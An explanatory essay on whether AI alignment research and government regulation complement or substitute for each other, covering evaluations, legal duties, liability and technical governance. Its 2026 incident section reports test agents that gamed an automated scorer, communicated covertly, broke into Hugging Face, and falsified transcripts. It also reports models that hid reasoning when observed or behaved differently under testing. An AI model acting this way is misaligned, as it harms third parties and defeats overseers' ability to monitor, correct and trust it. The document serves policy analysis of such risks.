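# Are Technical Alignment and Government Regulation Complements or Substitutes?

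## What does it mean for alignment and regulation to be complements or substitutes?

Technical alignment is the research and engineering that aims to make an AI system behave as its developers, its users or society intend. Government regulation of AI sets binding rules for developers, which a state can enforce by fining them, halting their work or holding them liable for harm. The two have largely the same purpose, though regulation acts on the firm rather than the system. Whether progress on one makes the other more or less valuable matters to legislators deciding what to require and to funders deciding what to pay for.

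Training a model against a written specification is a familiar example of technical alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer writes down how its system should behave, people or other AI models rate the system's outputs against that specification during training, and the developer refines the system until its outputs fit it more closely. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's "Model Spec" are two such specifications. The results are mixed, and Kolt and colleagues report that systems still produce falsehoods, flatter their users and leak private information.

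"Alignment" also refers to the property that this work tries to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that the intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions can conflict, and better technique does not settle whose count. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) argues that a system may carry out its operator's wishes faithfully and still deepen inequality or weaken democratic norms.

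The European Union's AI Act is an example of government regulation. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models, and providers can use a Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Providers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must still meet the Act's duties. The extra duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one.

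Self-regulation means rules that a firm or industry sets and enforces on itself without legal compulsion. The standard example is a frontier AI safety framework, in which a developer publishes if-then commitments, such as adding safeguards once its models reach a stated level of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

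### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers and regulators both need to know what a particular model is like, and they find out mainly by testing it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation, which some researchers call a propensity evaluation, tests what a model tends to do, such as deceive people or exceed its authorised scope. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes what a model can do when directed from what it does by default.

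Deception shows why evaluators need separate tests for what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Shevlane and colleagues list deception among the dangerous capabilities, by which they mean the skills of constructing a believable falsehood, predicting the effect of a lie, and keeping track of what to withhold. An evaluator can measure those skills by telling a model to deceive someone and scoring the attempt, but a high score is no evidence that the model would deceive anyone unprompted. To learn that, the evaluator has to set the model some other task in which deception would help it succeed, and observe whether it deceives.

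Shevlane and colleagues suggest that alignment evaluations look for models that pursue long-term goals nobody gave them, seek power, resist shutdown or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. In the extreme case, these tendencies lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The list also includes how well a model resists malicious users who want access to its dangerous capabilities, so alignment in this sense covers part of the problem of misuse.

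The capability test comes before the alignment test. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Anyone deploying such a model then needs very strong controls against misuse, and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended. A weak model with bad tendencies can do only limited damage, so the alignment test matters more the more capable the model proves to be.

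A developer can use test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either the developer's own staff or outsiders may run the tests. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed or registered by government, that checks a developer's safety practices.

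### The cross-effect

Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. Alignment and regulation are therefore complements if the same improvement in alignment adds more safety when regulation is stricter, and substitutes if it adds less.

To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, let *a* be the quality of alignment, *r* the strength of regulation and *S* the resulting safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

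Suppose alignment and regulation are independent layers of protection. Alignment stops a given harm with probability *a*, and regulation stops it with probability *r*. The harm gets through only if both fail, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), so *S* = *a* + *r* − *ar*. This is defence-in-depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as using multiple independent safeguards so that others remain if one fails.

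Now suppose that regulation provides no protection by itself and only makes firms apply the methods that alignment research produces. If *a* is how well the methods work and *r* is how often the law gets firms to use them, then *S* = *ar*. The table shows the effect of raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.6 in each case.

| Illustrative case | Regulation at *r* = 0.5 | Regulation at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
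| Independent layers: *S* = *a* + *r* − *ar* | *S* goes from 0.60 to 0.80, a gain of 0.20 | *S* goes from 0.92 to 0.96, a gain of 0.04 |
| Law makes firms apply alignment: *S* = *ar* | *S* goes from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20 | *S* goes from 0.18 to 0.54, a gain of 0.36 |

If alignment and regulation are independent layers, each unit of alignment (*a*) adds 1 − *r*. This gain shrinks as regulation (*r*) tightens, so the two are substitutes. If regulation works only through alignment, each unit of *a* adds *r*, which grows as regulation tightens, so the two are complements. At *r* = 0.5 the gain is the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only that gain could not tell which case applied.

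Alignment and regulation can be substitutes and still both be useful. With independent layers, safety is higher in every cell of the table, and better alignment always adds to it, though it adds less where the law already catches most harms.

Actual risks are probably a mixture. If a share *w* of the total follows the pattern *S* = *ar* and the rest follows the layered pattern, the cross-effect is 2*w* − 1, which is positive when *w* is more than half. Much of the disagreement about complements and substitutes can be read as disagreement about *w*. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found significant gaps between what governments want to achieve and the technical tools available for it. This supports a high *w*, because a rule that relies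 on a missing tool becomes much more effective when someone builds the tool. The layered pattern also requires the layers to be independent, and they are not if the regulator relies on the developer's own alignment tests, because one faulty test would defeat both.

Economists have asked the same question about two legal instruments, safety standards that apply before an accident and liability that applies after one. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, note that economists had generally viewed these as substitutes. They show that negligence liability alone is inefficient under uncertainty, and that regulation in advance can correct this. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a similar case for harms such as death or serious injury, where compensation can only be partial.

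These results are a useful precedent, but they show that two instruments do better together than either does alone, which can be true even when the cross-effect is negative, as in the layered case. The same caution applies to ordinary language about AI. Kolt and colleagues write that "legal alignment", their term for designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods, is not a substitute for regulating the actors who build AI, and that the two are mutually supportive. The first claim means that neither can replace the other, which could hold whatever the sign of the cross-effect. The second is closer to a claim that they are complements, and Kolt and colleagues support it by noting that regulation could secure researchers the access they need to evaluate deployed systems.

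### Three senses of the question

So far the question has been how much safety better alignment adds at a given level of regulation. Another question is whether progress in alignment makes legislators and voters more or less willing to support binding law. A third is how money and people are divided between the two, since a researcher or grant that goes to one may be lost to the other. Alignment and regulation could be complements in one of these respects and substitutes in another.

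Some writers treat alignment and regulation as alternative routes to safety but still find ways that one could help the other. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* sets the two against each other in its title, yet allows that states might use aligned AI systems to enforce some kinds of hardware regulation, in which case better alignment would strengthen the law. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a view common in AI safety: nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, so the best chance is to delay building one until somebody does. For people who hold that view, a law that slows development is worth having largely because it gives alignment research more time.

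The answer is more conditional in a formal model from Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents can divert some of it from productive work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was supposed to measure. Diversion raises the risk of a loss common to all firms, and each investor takes that risk as given. Owners can weaken the agents' incentive to divert capacity by paying for verification, which roughly corresponds to alignment spending.

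In this model, more verification does not necessarily raise human welfare if AI capacity stays the same. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the intended fall in diversion. However, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. Because one firm acting alone would have little effect on the common risk, this result can be read as a case for complements, with a public authority supplying the coordination that makes verification valuable. That reading assumes an actual law would bring about the shift, which the model does not show.

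Progress in alignment can weaken political support for regulation, even when the two are complements in producing safety. Suppose again that *S* = *ar*, and that *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If reassured legislators then let *r* fall from 0.9 to 0.3, safety ends where it began, at 0.18. With independent layers, the same changes reduce safety from 0.92 to 0.72. The numbers are again invented, but they illustrate how the political response to a technical advance can cancel the safety gain or leave safety lower than before. Alignment work might also increase support for regulation. For example, an evaluation that catches a model deceiving its users could persuade legislators to act when they otherwise would not have.

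A firm may deliberately use its alignment work to argue that law is unnecessary. This is a way of forestalling regulation, which means acting voluntarily so that a law does not pass or passes in a weaker form. Forestalling differs from federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state law.

Alignment and regulation compete for money and people when the budget is fixed, even if they are perfect complements in use. The cross-effect changes the best way to divide that budget. Suppose the budget allows *a* and *r* to add up to 1. If *S* = *ar*, an even split gives 0.25 and spending everything on one side gives 0. With independent layers, an even split gives 0.75 and spending everything on one side gives 1. This last result depends on the generous assumption that money alone can make either layer perfect. With diminishing returns and a ceiling on what each layer can reach, a mixed budget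 can be better for independent layers too.

The budget may not be fixed. The coordinated shift in Pinter's model moves money from AI capacity to verification without changing spending on regulation. Some people's work also supports both alignment and regulation. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts technical research priorities by policy area and includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its topics. A researcher who works on that topic serves both developers and regulators.

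Two opposed arguments dominate the debate. One is that alignment research has to come first, because a law can require only what developers are able to deliver, and they cannot yet reliably control how their most capable systems behave. On this view, rules passed before alignment research succeeds will legally bind firms but won't make their systems behave as required.

According to the other view, alignment work lets firms present themselves as responsible and regulate themselves in place of the state. As alignment progresses, legislators therefore see less need for binding law, and firms are left to judge their own safety.

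The argument from control and the argument from self-regulation could both be correct, even though the first implies that alignment and regulation are complements and the second implies that they are substitutes. The first is about how safety is produced, while the second is about political support.

### Four kinds of legal duty

A single number *r* also treats regulation as one thing, when laws impose duties of quite different kinds. Four matter most here.

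- A halting order forbids a developer to train or release a model, or compels it to withdraw one. It protects people however badly the model behaves, which makes it resemble an independent layer. If the order lifts once the developer has shown the model to be safe, better alignment also shortens it. A pacing rule is a related measure that limits how fast capabilities may grow, or ties that growth to progress on safeguards.
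- A process duty obliges a developer to take certain steps, such as assessing risks, keeping records and reporting incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a model's propensities, and the law firm BCLP reports that the Code's examples of these include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness". A developer can complete the steps with poor tests, but the assessment is then worth little, so the value of the duty rises with the quality of alignment research.
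- A performance standard sets a level of safety that the system itself must reach, and so presupposes a developer who can steer the system that far. This is close to the case *S* = *ar*. If nobody can meet the standard and the state enforces it anyway, it works as a halting order.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened, and leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. Better alignment methods give the developer a cheaper way to avoid paying. The incentive is weaker than it looks, because injured people may not sue and the firm may be unable to pay in full; *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* sets this defect against the regulator's own, imperfect information, and concludes that joint use is generally advantageous.

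It also matters who bears the duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator who sets a minimum safety standard for the creator of a general-purpose AI system, for the specialists who adapt it to particular uses, or for both. A weak standard imposed only on the specialists can backfire. Appropriate standards on both act as a commitment device and lead to greater safety and better performance than no regulation or regulation of one party alone. Similarly, in Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other. The invented formulas above assume that more regulation never reduces safety, but neither model supports that as a general rule.

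A rule that is strict on paper can also miss the risk it targets. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) examined four common proposals, for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concluded that each could do this or conflict with other public goals. Part of the problem is that it is sometimes not technically feasible to turn a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into something an official can check. Attaching a severe penalty to such a phrase adds little to *r*.

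## Can a law bind an AI system that its developer cannot control?

A legislature can give orders to a company, but what it cares about here is the behaviour of the company's models. The case for putting alignment research before law rests on that gap. It runs in four steps:

1. Law addresses persons, meaning people and organisations such as companies. It does not address models.
2. A duty of result obliges a person to bring about a stated outcome, so it presupposes that the person can do so.
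3. Developers cannot reliably determine how their most capable models behave.
4. Developers will therefore break duties of result about model behaviour, or everyone will come to ignore those duties.

Few writers defend every step of this argument, but several accept some of the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to defending them all. It observes that current rules assume firms can supervise their automated systems and intervene in them, which requires knowing how and why a system is acting. Autonomy makes this harder to know and weakens control, so a firm's internal governance may fail to identify or reduce the risk.

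*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims an impossibility theorem about assigning accountability in groups of people and AI agents. The theorem is meant to refute the assumption, common to the main governance frameworks, that good design can always keep humans meaningfully accountable. But it applies only to accountability as the paper defines it. A legislature can still make the developer liable for any harm its agents cause, even when nobody can trace that harm to one human choice.

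Others accept that developers lack control but draw a different conclusion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that governance should aim for "a modicum of order" and give up on absolute control. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that experts say "we cannot control" the technology, and he has proposed a law to ban superintelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Sanders can consistently treat the lack of control as the reason to legislate, because developers can comply with a ban on building a system even if they don't know how to control it.

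### Could the law address the model itself?

In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) reviews the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds it legally feasible. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet they have their own tax identity and segregated assets, and claimants and regulators can take action against them. A state could treat an AI agent similarly and collect fines from a pool of money or computing time set aside for it.

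The agent might still not obey the law. A fine on an investment fund works because the people who run the fund stand to lose from it. An AI agent responds to a fine only if its training has made it likely to, and producing such tendencies reliably is the alignment problem. Hernandez Delgado finds no robust method for guaranteeing in advance that an agent will follow the law, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while it is being evaluated and stops when oversight weakens.

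It is also unclear whether to train an agent on the letter of the law or its spirit. If trained on the letter, it may find a strategy that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. Training it on the spirit requires it to interpret purposes, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. The claim that law can address only persons is therefore too strong, but changing the law to address AI systems would not give anyone more control over the model.

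### Evidence about control from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full capabilities. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet, but the isolation failed.

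Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack. As the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board quickly joined in.

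Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, which makes the incident harder to blame on poor instructions. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, an Anthropic model hacked another company's systems under the mistaken impression that it was in a simulation. A developer might prevent that kind of error by separating tests from the real world more clearly, but this is less likely to help when a model correctly identifies the boundary and crosses it anyway.

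The incident has limits as evidence. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The experiments also involved tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. OpenAI had a great deal of influence over its models, but it could not rely on it in every run.

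The problem extends beyond one company and beyond prototypes. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems from several developers have attacked third parties, and that Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. The model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) raises a related concern that a single test reveals too little if an agent's compliance changes with the pressures of its environment.

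Even a developer that controls its model well can break an absolute duty. Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is about 63% after 10,000 runs and over 99% after 50,000. A popular model completes far more runs than that, so its developer will almost certainly break a law that allows no violations. Runs are also not always independent. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

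### The decisions that people make

A law can work by controlling the people who decide to train a model, release it or connect it to other systems, even if it cannot control the model itself. OpenAI's account of the months before the attack includes several such decisions. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

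Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A law could have required OpenAI to stop a run when it found unauthorised access, and to get an outside check before restarting. OpenAI could have obeyed both rules without knowing how to align the model.

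OpenAI has repeatedly stressed that it did not intend the break-ins. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Fordham legal scholar Zephyr Teachout answers that police and prosecutors still investigate when someone says the harm was unintended. A company can be responsible for running a dangerous test carelessly even if it had no idea what the model would do.

A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was for internal use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in the report that this use is safe. Such a duty would apply before any customer sees the model.

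This reply works only while people can make the decisions and know when one is needed. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day. The company presumably could have shut down the runs at any time, but for about a week it did not know it had a reason to. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that overseeing models becomes harder as they become more powerful.

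### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Some researchers would have regulators refuse permission for an AI system that its developer cannot control. Under this approach, the burden of proof matters. A model that nobody understands can go ahead if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) puts the burden on the developer and rejects the idea that powerful frontier systems are "safe unless proven unsafe".

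"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) focuses on long-term planning agents, AI systems that can plan and act strategically over extended periods. A 2024 summary of the paper from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen is a research fellow, describes a dilemma in testing them. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity, and a capable agent might take it. If the tester withholds any real opportunity, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what the agent would do with one.

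Both sides of this dilemma appeared in 2026. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that gave agents more opportunity than OpenAI had intended, and GPT-6 Astra could often detect that it was being tested. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This is stricter than an ordinary burden of proof, which an aircraft maker can meet by testing the aircraft, because Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely run the equivalent test on these agents.

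Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, has argued for a more general version of the burden since at least 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that his research is on how people can keep power over systems that become more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). In another statement for the Senate, he wrote that developers should bear the burden of rigorously demonstrating safety to regulators.

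Russell combines this burden with "red lines", things an AI system must never do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems do autonomously, and Russell's proposal includes the second kind. In an interview with Sinha, *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*, he concedes that it is very hard to say exactly where safe behaviour ends and unsafe begins. But some behaviour is obviously unacceptable, and his examples are AI systems copying themselves without control, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A regulator can enforce these limits without a complete definition of safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed one of these lines by breaking into other computers.

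Russell also admits that complying with red lines is very difficult in practice because nobody understands how these systems work, a point that an opponent of regulation could also make. He answers that a developer who cannot show compliance should not release the system. He compares this requirement to the rules for aeroplanes and medicines, and in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* he calls it a barrier across the track.

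How much proof to demand is a separate problem. According to The New World, Russell thinks a developer should show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. He compares this with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown. Testing alone could hardly show that a risk is that low. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million independent runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved as it would outside the test. No responsible tester would run a trial in which a failure would be catastrophic.

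Proof at that level would have to come partly from understanding how the model works, which is one aim of alignment research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* notes that a developer can more easily show a system to be safe when its capabilities are limited.

The drawback of this approach is that it holds back safe models as well as dangerous ones whenever the developer cannot tell them apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a personal reason for taking delay seriously: his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. He nonetheless wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

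Russell objects to relying on a slowdown because the extra time may run out before a developer has solved the safety problem. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his article for *The Guardian*, he compares a slowdown to Boeing launching a new aeroplane every year and hoping to have finished the tests. He would wait longer than a year if certification required it. His position makes sense if the potential harm is extinction, although it is harder to defend for a model whose worst plausible failure is serious but recoverable.

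### Which duties depend on control

Of the four kinds of legal duty described in the previous section, only a performance standard requires the developer to steer the model's behaviour.

| Duty | Must the developer be able to steer the model? | What the duty does require |
|---|---|---|
| Halting order | No | The ability to stop the model, including any copies |
| Process duty | No | Enough knowledge of the model's activity to report it accurately |
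| Performance standard | Yes, if the model is to operate | Reliable behaviour, or outside safeguards that catch failures |
| Liability | No | Enough money to pay and, for deterrence, a choice that changes the risk |

Any developer can obey an order not to train or release a model. Withdrawing a model already in use can be harder, because the developer has to reach every copy. Russell's red line against uncontrolled replication is especially important for this reason. If a model copies itself onto other people's computers, its developer may be unable to obey a later order to halt it. AP reports that some members of the US Congress want certain AI companies to preserve a "kill switch" so they can stop their systems after a breach. Such a duty would protect the state's ability to enforce its other rules.

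Many existing legal requirements are process duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises Californian and EU rules on incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection. A developer can report an incident even if it could not prevent it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents took steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Like reporting, an investigation is possible after control has failed, and it is useful because of that failure.

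Process duties still depend on accurate records, and a misaligned model can interfere with those. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers saw no case of an agent trying to fool people this way, but a regulator reading those transcripts would still have been misled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points to another weakness: a firm with better internal governance produces more detailed evidence that a regulator can use against it, so the prospect of liability can discourage firms from examining their own systems closely.

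The argument that law cannot bind is strongest for performance standards. If the law says that a model must never break into another computer, and nobody can train a model to be that reliable, then a developer who runs the model will eventually break the law. The state can then enforce the standard, which stops the model, or tolerate violations, which makes the standard meaningless. A government that depends on the industry for growth or military advantage may well tolerate them.

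Legislators can make a performance standard easier to meet by setting an acceptable failure rate, or by applying the standard to the whole system, including the safeguards around the model. If OpenAI is right that its product guardrails would have caught the behaviour in July, a system can meet a standard that its model would fail. The developer would then need to show that the safeguards do not fail at the same time as the model. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt this, because the agents defeated the isolation meant to contain them.

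### Liability without control

Liability needs a separate test, because a court can order a developer to pay for harm it could not have prevented. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it did not. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that product liability and tort law already apply to AI companies. It is harder to tell whether the threat of payment changes what developers do.

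Suppose that releasing a model would earn a firm a profit *B*, and that the release has a probability *p* of causing harm that costs *H*. The firm has assets *A*, and cannot pay more than that. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about money releases the model if

*B* > *p* × min(*H*, *A*).

In an invented example, releasing a model would earn a firm $2 billion in profit but carry a 1% chance of causing $300 billion in harm. The expected harm is $3 billion, which is more than the profit. A firm with assets of $500 billion expects to pay the full $3 billion, so it holds the model back. A firm with assets of $100 billion expects to pay only $1 billion, so it releases the model and leaves the victims to bear most of the loss.

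In this example the developer cannot lower the 1% risk, but liability still deters the richer firm because it can choose not to release the model. Liability can therefore deter a firm that cannot control its model, as long as the firm controls the release decision and can pay damages. A negligence rule works less well here, because if no precaution would have helped, the developer has not neglected one and avoids paying unless the court treats the release itself as careless.

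When precautions do work, limited assets also weaken the incentive to take them. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the risk in the example. It would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm but save the poorer firm only $0.5 billion in expected payments, so the firm would not buy it. The economic work in the previous section identified this defect of liability. It is worst for the largest harms, because no firm could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and nobody would survive an extinction to sue.

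Making the AI agent itself liable could worsen the problem. In the investment-fund model that Hernandez Delgado describes, claims are made against the fund, regardless of the management company's finances. If the same applied to an AI agent, *A* in the formula would be the money set aside for the agent, which might be far less than the developer's assets. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a large enough fund or by keeping the developer liable as well.

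Russell's proposed sanctions avoid part of the difficulty. Fortune (2023) reports that he wants regulators to remove a system from the market immediately if it crosses a red line, and to fine the developer 10% of its annual revenue. The fine does not depend on the size of the harm, so it can apply to a near miss that caused little damage. Most firms could pay it, and losing the product might cost them more. Russell argues that these sanctions would give companies "a huge incentive" to design systems that stay within the limits. But if no method exists for making a model safer, the sanctions can only deter companies from releasing it.

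### The form of the argument that survives

No legal duty can get a model to behave in a way that nobody knows how to achieve, no matter who bears the duty or how large the penalty is. The 2026 incidents support this claim for the most capable models. It weakens the case for performance standards that developers cannot meet and governments will not enforce. The case for halting orders or a burden of proof is unaffected, because people can comply with them by not going ahead. The case for liability is weaker only where the firm cannot pay or a negligence rule excuses it.

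The argument would be much stronger if people could no longer notice what a model was doing or stop it. Orders to halt the model would then fail along with performance standards, and the law could require only payment from the developer. The law can therefore most dependably govern the early decisions about whether to train a model and what to connect it to. If a government waits for proof that control has been lost, its orders may no longer have any effect.

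## What does alignment research supply that compliance with the law requires?

A developer that must report on a risk needs a way to measure it. For example, a law might require developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, much as the EU's Code of Practice asks of providers of the most advanced models. To comply, a developer would have to define loss of control in testable terms, measure its model's tendency towards it, change the model if the result is bad, monitor the model in use, and give an outsider evidence of all this. Alignment research supplies most of the methods for measuring and changing the model. The other steps depend more on technical AI governance, a neighbouring field.

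### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The definition mostly excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer, which belongs to safety and alignment research. For example, training a model to accept being shut down is alignment work, while a method for confirming that a developer released the same model it tested is technical AI governance. The boundary is unclear in places, especially around computer security.

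The field covers six capacities, or things that governments, developers or outside researchers need to be able to do. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues pair four of these with each of four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other two, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply across all the targets. The examples below apply the capacities to loss of control.

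| Capacity | Meaning | Example for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Testing whether a model resists shutdown |
| Access | Interacting with a system, including its internals, and obtaining data about it | Letting an outside tester examine a model before release |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built or how it behaves | Confirming that the tested model is the one in use |
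| Security | Protecting a system from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Preventing the theft of a model that its developer could then no longer stop |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and legal requirements into technical procedures or standards | Deciding which behaviours count as loss of control |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Studying how AI development and its effects are changing | Comparing incidents across developers |

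Many of the tools that laws assumed did not exist in 2024. Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared the available tools with the EU's AI Act, two US documents (a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a 2023 executive order, since revoked), and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They found gaps in all four areas they examined:

- **Data.** The EU wanted developers to reduce bias in their datasets, but researchers had no agreed technical definition of fairness.
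- **Computing power.** The EU and the US required developers to report very large training runs, but nobody had a method for checking whether such a run was under way.
- **Models.** The EU and the US required developers to test for dangerous capabilities and other risks. For many of those risks no test existed.
- **Outputs.** China required recommendation services to promote "mainstream values". Methods for training a model on written principles could not make it follow them every time.

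Better alignment would help with the last of these gaps and, through alignment evaluations, with part of the third. It would not reveal a hidden training run. The survey is good evidence that regulation and technical research are complements, but weaker evidence that regulation and alignment are, because much of the missing research was not about alignment.

### Defining loss of control

Loss of control concerns the relationship between people and a system, so a tester cannot measure it directly in the model. The developer first has to define it in terms of behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or gaining unauthorised access.

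Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list this kind of translation as an open problem. Their main example is the amount of computation used in training, which regulators have treated as a rough measure of risk when trying to single out the most dangerous models. But a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its training is well targeted. Many systems also result from several rounds of data preparation and training, and it is unclear which rounds should count towards the total. Computation is still fairly easy to count, whereas a measure closer to the actual danger would require researchers to know which properties of a system predict harm.

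Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues found that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO, the international standards body, often lacked the detail needed to judge objectively whether a system complied. They also warned that a licensing scheme based on weak safety tests could create a false sense of security.

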